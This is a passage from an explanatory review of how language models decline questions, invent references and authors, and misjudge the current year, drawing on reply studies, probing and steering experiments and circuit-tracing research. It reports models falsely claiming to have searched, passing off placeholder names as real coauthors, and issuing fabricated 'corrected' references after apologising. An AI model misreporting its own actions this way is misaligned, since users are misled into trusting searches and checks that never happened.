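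Some models offered to help if the user supplied the data, which someone asking this question would seldom have.

The referrals were the most useful replies. Every researcher in the sample had a Google Scholar profile, so a user who followed the advice would have found one. In one reply, Mixtral produced a statement that it couldn't find the researcher, followed by seven steps for looking up the person's articles on Google Scholar. Those steps would probably have led to the researcher's profile.

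Claims that a researcher isn't documented are worse, because they present a gap in the model's memory as a fact about the world. One DeepSeek R1 reply included the suggestion that a researcher might be "early-career/fictional". Some of its replies attached a date to such claims, and the dates differed. All these researchers had records in two large databases and more than 100 citations. A reader could easily come to doubt from such a reply that a real person had published anything.

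A false report of a search does even more damage. If a librarian searches three databases and finds nothing, that is fairly good evidence that a paper or person is missing from them. Mixtral wrote that its search "didn't yield any results", but it had not searched, so its reply provided no such evidence. Llama 4 Scout gave sensible advice about where to look, but then made a similar claim, writing that "based on my search" it couldn't verify any coauthors.

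We can only guess why models write this. People who answer questions for others often write phrases such as "I searched but couldn't find", usually after actually searching. A model may have learned to use the phrase in apologies without learning that it is true only if a search took place. This would be the same kind of error as inventing a reference, except that the false statement is about the model's own actions.

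### Why a refusal can end in a list of names

All 15 ungrounded examples contain placeholder names and a warning somewhere in the reply. Some of the names are obviously generic. One Mixtral reply gave 28 names, starting with John Doe and Jane Smith and then going alphabetically from Alice Johnson to Zachary Thompson, with "Queen King" for Q.

The required format is a likely cause of the invented names. The prompt asked for a certain number of coauthors' names, separated by slashes, and a model that can't recall the coauthors can still follow those instructions. Several of Mixtral's replies included this explanation, describing the invented names as an example of how to format the list. Another reply introduced a list of 17 made-up names and contained exactly 17.

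Left-to-right writing could add to the effect. Once a reply contains "here's a hypothetical example", a list of names is the most natural continuation.

Other tests fit this explanation. When Thelwall asked for set details of each article, GPT-4o-mini filled gaps with "University of XYZ". But nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly by asking the coauthor question with and without the number and the slashes. A required format can't be the whole cause, because models in the forced author test usually gave invented names with no warning. Placeholder replies probably require both a format to fill and some training to admit ignorance.

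The warnings can fail when they come after the names. In one reply, Llama 4 Scout introduced 18 Chinese names as "common co-authors in the field" and stated only afterwards that they were random. In another, it wrote "based on available data" before the list and stated after it that the data was simulated. Someone who copies only the list from either reply gets believable false coauthors without the warning.

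Software could make the same mistake. People usually ask for slashes so that a program can split the reply into names, and a simple program would ignore the warning or store it as part of a name. Kalhor and Mashhadi avoided this by filtering, but they don't explain how they recognised unsupported lists. If they relied on surnames, the placeholder name Chen could have matched a real coauthor's and kept the whole list in the results.

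### When asking for the document is correct

Asking for the document is the right reply when the user evidently meant to include it. Carlini (2024), in *My benchmark for large language models*, published nearly 100 tests based on his own conversations with models. For example, one prompt asks for the title, author and year of "each of the 6 reference in the following paper" in a machine-readable format, but has only three unfilled slots, labelled as the paper's title, body and references, where the paper should be.

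This is a question about copying, not recall. No amount of parametric memory could supply the answer, because the prompt doesn't identify the paper. (It isn't clear whether Carlini left the slots empty on purpose. The description of the test mentions only references that don't exist.)

In two sets of five replies, the model asked for the paper every time. In a third set of five, each reply listed six references. Four of these lists began with "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", and most of the other references on those four lists are also real and well known. Most of these references would pass a check that they exist, even though the model had no paper to take them from. The model also listed a second author for "Batch Renormalization", which Sergey Ioffe wrote alone.

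Google's Gemini Pro gave a different kind of list in each of three attempts. The first was about extracting key phrases from text. The second mixed real papers on images and language with "A Deep Dive into Image Captioning Models" by John Smith and Jane Doe. The third ran from "Example Title 1" to "Example Title 6". John Smith and Jane Doe are stock placeholder names, but when they appear among real papers without a warning, they become part of a fabricated reference.

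A second language model graded the replies. It was told that the paper had no references and that the "student" should pass for answering with something like "There are no references". A student who listed any paper failed. A program then searched the grader's verdict for the words "student passes".

These instructions don't cover the best reply, which is to ask for the paper. A model that does this neither says there are no references nor lists any. The grader passed nine of the ten replies that asked for the paper. The one it failed asked the user to "provide the paper body and references", which is nearly the same wording as in the replies that passed.

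In another case the grader first reasoned that the student did not pass, then that the student hadn't met the conditions for failing either. It chose a pass as the closest option. So the sensible replies mostly got the right mark, but partly because the grader applied its instructions loosely.

Grading would be better if it accounted for the missing paper and had a separate category for requests to see it. The same problem could affect much larger studies. If software sorts replies only into correct, false and "I don't know", someone has to decide where "Could you paste the paper?" belongs, and the measured rate of declining to answer depends on that decision.

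Carlini stresses that his benchmark is not an academic one, and a handful of replies to one prompt isn't enough to rank the models. The replies do show that when a model asks for the document, its response can be right or nearly useless, depending on whether the user has it.

### Advice to consult a statistician, then false references

A chatbot may refer the user to an expert on one question and invent an answer to the next. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia*, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot to help plan a study of brain scans from people taking antipsychotic drugs. It gave sensible general suggestions about the method. When Emsley asked specific questions about the statistical analysis, it replied with generalities and advised consulting a statistician.

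Emsley then asked which parts of the brain would be of particular interest. ChatGPT suggested the thalamus, which surprised him, so he asked for supporting literature and received five references. The first was a well-known study, but it didn't focus on the thalamus. He searched PubMed and Google Scholar by author, title and journal but couldn't find three of the other four, and their digital identifiers led to unrelated papers.

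He told ChatGPT to check one of the wrong references. It apologised and supplied a "correct" version, which was also wrong, and so was its third attempt. The apology gave the impression that it had checked the reference. A model with no search tool can't look the reference up, so it can only write another one from the same memory.

ChatGPT could probably have said something useful about statistical analysis, which textbooks cover at length, but it advised Emsley to see a statistician. In the same conversation, it readily produced references to studies of the thalamus under antipsychotic treatment, a subject on which it had much less information. If the referral had reflected a general ability to detect its own limits, we would expect more caution about the references. It was more likely a learned response to certain topics or kinds of question.

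This is one person's account from 2023. Emsley summarises the advice about the statistician without quoting it, and the published supplements contain the false references and a later editorial written by ChatGPT. The episode shows that a referral and a fabrication can occur in the same conversation, but it can't show how often that happens.

### What training probably contributed

A model most likely learns replies like these in post-training. A developer can ask a model questions with known answers, find the ones it consistently gets wrong, and train it to admit ignorance when asked them. The examples have to match what that particular model has learned. Otherwise, the training could teach it to withhold facts it has learned or to keep guessing at facts it hasn't.

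Some of the wording in the coauthor test seems to come from post-training. One Mixtral reply begins with a statement that it is a large language model trained by Mistral AI, which is unlikely to come from ordinary web pages written before the model existed. Eleven of the 30 replies, including some from all three models, also mention a lack of "real-time" access or information. The phrase doesn't suit the question very well, because most of a researcher's coauthorships are years old. It looks like a stock disclaimer for questions about the weather or share prices that has spread to questions about the past.

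That is still inference, because we can't tell from the replies alone which examples DeepSeek, Meta or Mistral used in training. The phrase could also have come from web pages that quote other chatbots, or from training on another chatbot's replies. Comparing each model with its version from before post-training would show whether these refusals appear only afterwards.

The best documentation of what a developer wants comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The version from October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), includes expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules of an earlier version together with their level of authority. Several of them bear on questions about references:

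| Rule | Level | Reply it might encourage or discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Express uncertainty | Guideline | Encourages hedging or declining |
| State assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate | Guideline | Encourages asking for a spelling or a missing document |
| Do not lie | User | Discourages claims of a search that never happened |
| Avoid factual, reasoning and formatting errors | User | Discourages invented references and broken formats |
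| Provide information without giving regulated advice | Developer | May encourage referral to a professional |

(The rules come from the list, and the last column is interpretation.)

When instructions conflict, the order that OpenAI published in September 2025 ranks guidelines lowest, below the user's instructions. A user who demands only a list of names might therefore override the guideline on expressing uncertainty. But the rule against factual errors ranks higher than a guideline, so the order doesn't clearly permit inventing the names. Labelled placeholders are one way to keep to the format without presenting anything false as fact, which may be why they seem a natural compromise. These rules can't directly explain the coauthor replies, though, because none of those models came from OpenAI.

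In March 2026 OpenAI also announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". In August it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec. These aims are compatible, since a model can drop a pointless caveat and still state that it has no database. But the same training examples could easily affect both, so a model that learns to avoid dead ends may also become less likely to stop at "I don't know".

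Developers seem to balance refusal against hallucination differently. When OpenAI compared models without browsing, the Claude models often refused, whereas its own o3 and o4-mini refused less and hallucinated more. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own biography, and several invented nothing, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5. His test covers only one person, and a model could avoid inventing anything by declining every question.

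Published rules also describe intended behaviour, so they can't prove what caused a particular reply. A system prompt is stronger evidence, because the model receives it along with the question. In the published prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic instructs the model to suggest a web search for events after its training cutoff that it can't verify. If the model suggests searching for a recent paper, that instruction is a likely cause.

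Advice to consult experts is the least documented of these replies. The rule on regulated advice presumably concerns fields such as medicine and law, and statistics is not normally regulated that way. In December 2025, OpenAI added a rule about encouraging teenagers to involve trusted adults or professionals, but it applies only when the teenagers face credible risks. Neither rule covers a scientist planning an analysis or looking for a reference, and both versions are later than Emsley's conversation.

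ChatGPT could have learned the advice from ordinary text instead, since guides to medical research often recommend involving a statistician early. Human raters may also have preferred replies that sounded responsible. Either explanation would account for why ChatGPT suggested an expert for statistics but not for references, because guides rarely recommend consulting one before citing a paper.

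## Studies of model internals: what can be detected before the answer

A model can decline at the right moments only if something in its computation differs between a paper it can recall and one it can't. Researchers can't tell from replies alone whether such a difference exists, since a chatbot may decline only because it learned to be cautious about certain topics. They have therefore examined the numbers a model computes before it writes anything, and found that these contain information about how familiar a paper or name is. But familiarity is a rough guide to whether the model can recall the answer, and models often answer even when the numbers indicate low familiarity.

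### Reading familiarity from a model's activations

A model processes a prompt in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, known as activations, for every token. Activations change with the prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

Probing tests what information a model's activations contain. Researchers record the activations for many prompts and fit a simple formula that uses them to predict some property of the prompt. If the formula also works on prompts they left out of the fitting, the activations carry information about that property.

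Zhong and colleagues probed for citation counts. They couldn't use the models from their author test, whose activations they had no access to, so they gave the same 9,108 papers to two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts writing names, condensed them into 100 numbers and fitted

predicted log(citations + 1) = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀₀a₁₀₀

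The a's are the 100 numbers for a paper, and fitting sets b and the w's. The team scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| What the predictor uses | Qwen3-32B | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Field, year, number of authors and title length | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| The text of the title | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Activations | 0.615 | 0.585 |
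| Activations, after removing what the title predicts | 0.520 | 0.483 |
| Activations, with the citation counts shuffled | −0.003 | −0.002 |

The signal was strongest in the middle-to-late layers. It was weak at the last token of the answer, so it doesn't come from the names the model wrote. It was also present within single fields, with an average R² of 0.589 for Qwen and 0.563 for Mistral.

With an R² of 0.615, the probe's typical estimate is off by a factor of about four, according to a rough calculation from the make-up of the sample. A paper with 100 citations might be estimated at 25 or 400. The probe is much better at telling highly cited papers from rarely cited ones. Given one paper from the most cited quarter and one from the least cited quarter, a version for Qwen ranked them correctly 97.5% of the time. For a cited and an uncited paper, the figure was 83%.

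Zhong and colleagues interpret the signal as familiarity with the particular paper. This is plausible, but a large model might also be better than the small tools in the title test at estimating how influential a paper became. Testing papers published after the training cutoff would distinguish the two explanations, because the models can't have been trained on them. The sample ends in 2019, so it includes no such papers.

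The signal tracks errors only loosely. Zhong and colleagues sorted the papers into ten equal groups by their predicted citations. Qwen's average error in naming authors was 0.994 in the lowest group and 0.843 in the highest, where papers had an average of 2,394 citations. If a developer used this signal to make Qwen decline to answer for all but the highest group, most of the author lists it still gave would be badly wrong, because the activations can indicate that a paper is famous even when the model can't recall who wrote it.

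### What happens when researchers change the signal

A signal inside a model may have no effect on its answers. Zhong and colleagues first examined this with a mediation estimate, which measures how much of the link between citations and errors the probe's prediction accounts for. In an invented example, the error is 9 points lower for better-known papers than for obscure ones, but the difference shrinks to 3 points among papers with the same predicted score. The score then accounts for 6 of the 9 points, or 67%.

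The estimates were 67.3% for Qwen (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%) and 51.9% for Mistral (43% to 61%). These figures measure how closely the signal is associated with errors, but they don't establish that it causes them. A thermometer's reading would account for most of the link between the month and the number of people wearing coats, but moving its needle by hand wouldn't change how many people wear them. Similarly, the probe's score might simply be a better measure than citation count of how often a paper appeared in the training data.

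Steering means changing a model's activations directly. Zhong and colleagues averaged a model's activations separately over papers it had attributed correctly and papers it had attributed wrongly, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that they could add to the activations or subtract from them. For each model, they took 50 papers that it otherwise attributed correctly and shifted its activations towards the average for wrong attributions. They repeated this with a direction taken from the citation probe and with five random directions of the same size.

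| Hallucination rate | Qwen3-32B | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 36% |
| Pushed towards wrong answers | 70% | 82% |
| Pushed towards low citations | 58% | 64% |
| Pushed in random directions | 30–48% | 48–52% |

This is better evidence of causation than the mediation estimate, because the researchers changed only the activations. But pushing them in a random direction also raised the rate considerably, so part of the increase comes from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. Pushing towards low citations raised the rate 10 to 12 points more than the worst random direction did, or only five or six papers out of 50.

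Steering the other way, to make obscure papers register as famous, didn't help the models name authors they had got wrong before. That makes sense, since it doesn't supply the authors' names. So Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the direction is the mechanism behind the errors, or that steering could fix them. Their prompt also gave the models no option to decline, so these tests can't show whether the signal could trigger a refusal.

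### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

The most detailed evidence on refusals comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studied the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a rhyme. They traced which features influenced each other on a given prompt, then tested the result by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

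One pair of prompts asked which sport a person plays. Claude answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan but apologised for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The account that Lindsey and colleagues give has four steps:

1. The chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. A name in the question activates "unknown name" features, which add to that push.
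3. If the name is familiar, features specific to that person activate "known answer" features.
4. The "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model answers.

Batkin's name doesn't trigger the third step, so the model apologizes. The word "sport" also activates features that push the model to name one, but they are too weak to override the apology. When the team removed the chat format and had the model continue "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". This suggests that the model learned to guess in pre-training and to refuse by default in post-training.

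Anthropic calls this default counter-intuitive in its plain-language summary of the research. The default is also hard to reconcile with the strong claim that post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error, since at least one developer seems to have trained its model in the opposite direction.

The interventions mostly support the account. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of basketball.

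Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to name papers by particular researchers. Claude replied that it couldn't confidently name any by Josh Batson, who co-wrote their study. For Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy didn't write that paper, but it is real and famous, so a reader who checked only that it exists would accept the answer.

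On the Karpathy question, several of the same "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Weakening them substantially strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually led Claude to decline. On the Batson question, none of the "known answer" features were active, and switching them on made Claude invent an answer. So Claude probably answered the Karpathy question because it recognised his name, even though it couldn't correctly recall one of his papers.

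This explains how a model can decline for obscure people and still give wrong answers about famous ones. It may also help explain why Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model in the same line, declined only 15% of the time in the biomedical test. Those questions were about medical topics and contained no unfamiliar name to strengthen the refusal. If a familiar topic suppresses the refusal as a familiar name does, a model could easily start writing a reference it can't finish. Nobody has traced such a case in these studies, so this is a guess.

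The account has limits. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question, although the four steps suggest it might be. Lindsey and colleagues also had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes. The Karpathy reply is a single case in one small model.

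Earlier work by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), *Do I Know This Entity?*, makes the basic idea more credible. They found directions in a model's activations that mark whether it recognises a person or thing. Shifting a chat model's activations along these directions could make it refuse questions about familiar entities or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. They identified the directions using the model as it was before chat training, so post-training seems to have attached refusals to an existing recognition signal. Shifting the activations also disrupted the parts of the model that carry facts about an entity to the position where it writes the answer.

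*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) traces some of this recognition to individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing the neuron for a particular entity made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity, but nearly unaffected at recalling facts about others. It still continued the prompt fluently, so at least in this model, which has had no chat training, losing access to a fact doesn't automatically prevent an answer. The effect was weaker in other model families.

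### Asking several times who wrote a reference

Most users can't inspect a model's activations, but they can ask the same question again and compare the answers. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, on models that are now well out of date. They took the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare the details.

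The team asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as fabricated if a Bing search for the exact title found no match. By this test, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles and 59.6% of ChatGPT's were fabricated. Four computer scientists checked 100 of the GPT-4 titles, and each agreed with the Bing result on at least 99.

For each title, the team then asked the same model in three separate conversations who wrote it. The model also compared the answers and estimated how much the names overlapped. The average overlap is the reference's score.

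Take the title "Affordable Sensing of Mire Hydrology", which no one wrote. Suppose a model answers "Tamm and Saar", then "Tamm and Kask", then "Lepik and Oja". The first two answers share half their names and the other two pairs share none, so the score is

(50% + 0% + 0%) / 3 ≈ 17%

If the model gives the same author names every time for "Attention Is All You Need", that title scores 100%. A user who keeps only references that score above 50% would keep this real paper and drop a fake one that scores 50% or less.

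With GPT-4, a real title scored higher than a fabricated one about 88% of the time. Asking ten times whether the reference exists did about as well, at 89%. The models in GhostCite did far worse at this, but they were tested on more misleading fakes. For ChatGPT and the largest version of Llama 2, asking for the authors worked better than asking whether the reference exists. Neither method worked well with the smaller Llama models.

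Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in a sense "know" when it is inventing a reference, and that changing how it generates text might therefore reduce the problem without retraining. The first conclusion needs care, because the method can fail in both directions. For example, GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times, because the title resembled that of a real book they wrote, *Introduction to Operations Research*.

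The opposite failure occurs when a title is real but the model can't recall its authors. In Zhong and colleagues' author test, models got nearly all author names wrong for ordinary papers, so the check could easily flag many real papers as fake. It detects whether a model reliably associates particular names with a title, and only indirectly whether the paper exists. Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive".

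Later evidence on this kind of check is mixed. The repeated attempts and agreement checks in earlier sections gave encouraging results. But Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, report a poor result for semantic entropy, a more elaborate check in the same spirit. It groups several answers by meaning and calculates

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of answers in one group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly into two groups, it is 0.69. High entropy should therefore warn that the model is guessing.

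Across ten open models, entropy distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions only about 53% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. The questions weren't about references, though, and many were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer or because the supplied text left something out. A model that declined such a question every time would give consistent replies, so the method could count appropriate refusals as confidence. The result is a reason not to rely on agreement for every kind of question, but it doesn't overturn the findings on references.

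### Errors that pass the check

The answer "Hillier and Lieberman" is an example of an error that a model repeats with apparent confidence. For the trivia tests in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu and colleagues set the threshold for such errors at a model's average confidence in its correct answers. If a model repeats its correct answers in 80% of attempts on average, a wrong answer that it repeats in 90% counts as a confident error.

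The table measures confidence by agreement between repeated answers.

| Model | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Confident errors, share of wrong answers | Confident errors, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8% | 20.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4% | 53.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 32.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7% | 41.9% | 10.4% |

The larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were confident. The larger Llama model made more confident errors in total than the smaller one, although it is also a newer version, so size may not be the only cause. If this pattern holds for references, a better model would need fewer checks, but repeating the question would catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

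Other measures of confidence don't solve the problem. The share of errors that counted as confident was often higher when the model stated its confidence in words. Combining agreement with two other measures reduced that share from 41.9% to 33.9% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 53.2% to 44.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. The threshold is also demanding because it is an average over correct answers, many of which must fall below it. A developer who rejected every answer below the threshold would reject those correct answers and still accept the confident errors.

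Xu and colleagues also report that asking a model to reconsider does little, because the model tends to repeat confident errors. In their experiments on artificial training data, these errors became more common when false information made up a larger share of the data and when it was more consistent. Reference lists are a plausible source of consistent errors, such as the wrong title that recurred in the published papers examined in GhostCite. A model that learned such an entry could repeat it every time, and the error might not show in its activations or its repeated answers.

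### From a signal to a refusal

Even where a warning sign exists, it often isn't enough to make a model decline. Nguyen and colleagues measured this on questions of three kinds: open questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions that need several facts, one of which is missing. They looked at the score a model gives each possible first token of its reply and calculated

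margin = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts a refusal

A positive margin favours answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

The margin was higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so the models had information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

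Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and declining to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that promote declining become more common later, but their effect is often too weak to reverse a decision to answer. These findings are compatible with the Anthropic account, in which recognising a name suppresses the refusal, but the two studies examined different models and kinds of question.

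Making the refusal components moderately stronger led the models to answer fewer unanswerable questions (20%, down from 30%) but also to decline more answerable ones (42%, up from 32%).

Nguyen and colleagues got better results with a small additional network, which they trained on labelled examples to read the selected components and decide whether the model should answer. Correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%, and needless refusals fell from 32% to 13%. The gains were smaller on two other sets of questions. A much simpler formula achieved most of the improvement, so the information was fairly easy to read.

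Unwarranted answers fell less than the headline result suggests. If the questions were evenly split between answerable and unanswerable, as the published rates imply, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell only from about 30% to 25%. Most of the improvement came from answering questions that the models had needlessly declined.

A detectable signal can support better decisions about when to decline, but a model doesn't necessarily use it without further training or an added control. What the signal measures is also a problem for references, because Nguyen and colleagues don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, and the question of who wrote a paper nearly always has an answer. A similar control for references would need to be trained on papers whose authors that model can and can't recall. Training it on famous and obscure papers instead would teach it to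 recognise familiarity, and it would probably let through answers like the one about Karpathy.

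## Years and recent papers that models say do not exist

A model asked about a paper published after its training cutoff should answer that it has no information about it. Chatbots sometimes claim instead that the paper is fake or that its publication year is still in the future. Researchers have found that models tend to assume the current date is earlier than it is, and that many label real recent references as false. But nobody seems to have measured how often a chatbot denies that a real paper exists when a user asks who wrote it.

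### Four claims about a recent paper

Take the invented 2026 peatland paper by Tamm and colleagues again. Suppose a user asks about it in October 2026, and the model's training data ends in December 2024. The model has no search tool, and its input doesn't include the date. It could make any of these claims:

| Claim | What the model would need to know | Is it sound? |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no information after December 2024." | Its own training cutoff | Yes |
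| "2026 has not happened yet." | Today's date | No |
| "That paper does not exist." | Every paper published up to today | No |
| "My training data ends in October 2023." | Its own training cutoff | No, the date is wrong |

The false claims can support each other. A model that wrongly states the year is 2024 can argue logically that a paper from 2026 can't exist yet. A user may find this argument more convincing than a bare denial.

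A missing memory doesn't justify the denial either. Suppose 90% of the papers that users ask about are real, and the model recalls a real paper with probability r. If it recalls nothing, the chance that the paper is real is

0.9 × (1 − r) / (0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.1)

Suppose a paper has a 90% chance of being real, and the model does not recall it. If the paper is supposedly famous, the model might have a 95% chance of recalling it if it were real. Failing to recall it then lowers the chance that it is real to 31%, so some doubt is reasonable. If the paper is from after the training cutoff, the model could not recall it even if it were real, so the failure is no evidence and the chance stays at 90%. These figures assume that the model never seems to recall an imaginary paper.

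### Two ways to find a model's current year

In August 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues published a study of what language models treat as the current year. They measured this in two ways. The two measurements gave similar results in finished models but depended on different parts of training.

For one measure, the team gave the model ten prompts, such as a request for a story that starts with the current year, and averaged the years in its answers. We can call this average the stated year.

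The other measure uses verb tense. A model will probably continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". For each year in turn, the team compared the probability of the past forms (was, were) with that of the present and future forms (is, are, will). The tense-based year is the first one for which the present and future forms together are more likely. They grouped present and future because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2030 there is an election".

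The tense measure works even on base models, which have had only pre-training. Across 13 of them, its estimate of the year their training data ended was off by an average of 0.85 years. A version that also included the month was off by 0.75 years on average, although more than half of that error came from one model, for which the estimate was five years off. The tense pattern also held with other sentences, including ones that put the verb before the year.

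### Where the two years come from

The team followed OLMo2-1B through its training. OLMo2-1B is a small open model whose developer publishes its training data. The model's pre-training had two stages, one on general web text and one on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection.

| After this stage | Tense-based year | Stated year | Probability the model gave its stated year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 2021 | 2015 ± 2.3 | 4.3% |
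| Chosen text | 2023 | 2011 ± 15.0 | 6.1% |
| First step of post-training | about 2023 | 2023 ± 0.0 | 60.0% |

(The ± figures show how much the answers varied between prompts.)

The model learned the tense-based year in pre-training, and post-training barely changed it. The team counted how often each year appeared with each tense in samples of the training text, and the counts shifted between the two stages in much the same way.

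The year the model gave as the current year was unstable until post-training, when it settled on 2023, the most common year in the post-training examples. To test whether those examples were the cause, the team trained new versions of the model. When they removed every example that contained a year, the model settled on 2021. When they instead shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted too and was within one year of the target in all eight versions, including one that answered 2223.

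If a chatbot's post-training examples mostly mention 2023, it will probably give 2023 as the current year, even when that is wrong, until its input indicates a different year.

Inside the model, the tense-based year works rather like recall of a fact. The team ran the larger OLMo2-7B on two prompts with different years and copied a small part of the activations at the year's last token from one run to the other. The verb tense changed to match the copied year. Copying from a phrase with no year, such as "In summary there", did not have this effect.

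They found no such consistent mechanism for the stated year. When they switched off parts of the network one at a time, the parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question. The first token of the prompt was often the most influential, even when it had nothing to do with time.

### Telling the model what year it is

Putting the year in the system prompt can correct the year a model states, but may not correct the year implied by its verb tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested each year from 1900 to 2250 on a version of OLMo2-1B that had been post-trained with this kind of prompt. The stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but the tense-based year matched in only 1.7%. A version not trained with such prompts stated the right year about half the time.

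The 1.7% match rate is low partly because few of the 351 target years are realistic. The tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030 in all of these tests, so it could match at most 12 of the targets, and it matched about six. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the tense-based year was 2029, but when the prompt gave 2223, it stayed at 2023. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can't move the tense-based year very far, but it doesn't rule out a shift of a year or two, which would be enough for most chatbots.

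When the prompt gave the year, three of the Qwen3.5 models always stated it correctly, but Google's Gemma3-27B did so for only 29.6% of the target years. The tense-based year followed the prompt most often in the largest Qwen3.5 model, at 53.3%.

Changing the weights didn't solve the problem. The team could edit either year on its own, but editing one left the other almost unchanged.

A chatbot might therefore state correctly that it is 2026 and still treat "2026" in a reference as a future date. This is an inference, because the study didn't test citations. When the prompt named an event instead of a year, such as the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, the OLMo2 models strongly preferred the past tense, although their training data ended in 2023. So if the tense association causes denials, a reference containing "2026" should trigger them more often than the title alone, which could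 be tested.

### Why the present comes out too early

The tense-based year was earlier than the year the training data ended in eight of the 13 base models, the same in four and later in one.

We should expect this if the training text contains little about the last months before the cutoff. People keep writing about a period for years afterwards. Suppose writers produce 100 pages about each month's events during that month and 20 more in every later month. By the end of December 2024, there would be 560 pages about January 2023 and only 100 about December 2024. The training text of OLMo2 has an even longer lag. The most common year in phrases of the form "In [year]" was 2008 in one pre-training stage and 2010 in the other.

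The way developers collect text adds to the lag. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which is the date up to which the model's knowledge of a given source, such as Wikipedia, extends. They found that the two often differ drastically and identified two causes. Removing duplicates from training data is difficult, and errors affect which versions of a page remain. Each new release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, also contains a lot of older material.

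Their method looks for the period whose text the model predicts best. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared it with the tense measure.

| Model | Training data ends | Tense-based year | Estimate from the *Dated Data* method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | early 2023 | 2021 | January 2020 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
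| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |
| Llama3.1-8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

The *Dated Data* estimates were earlier than the training cutoffs for all 13 models, by 2.71 years on average. Van Adrichem and colleagues count this gap as error, which is fair if the aim is to find the last date in the training data. But Cheng and colleagues set out to measure the age of the text that a model has learned best, and part of the problem they describe is that this text can be years older than the cutoff.

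Tests of factual knowledge also show gaps before a model's official cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025. They had another model score each answer from 0 to 2, then used a statistical method to look for dates when the scores dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, whose cutoff Anthropic gives as January 2025, averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards.

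Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drop reflects separate phases of training. That may be right, but at least a dozen models from nine developers show a drop in the same month, February 2023, and it seems unlikely that all nine developers ended a training phase then. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the developers may have relied on the same web archives, which covered later events less well.

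A model may also have information from a few months after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about unreliable answers, not to guarantee that the model has no later information. Some cutoffs cover only pre-training, so later information can enter through user ratings that the developer collected afterwards.

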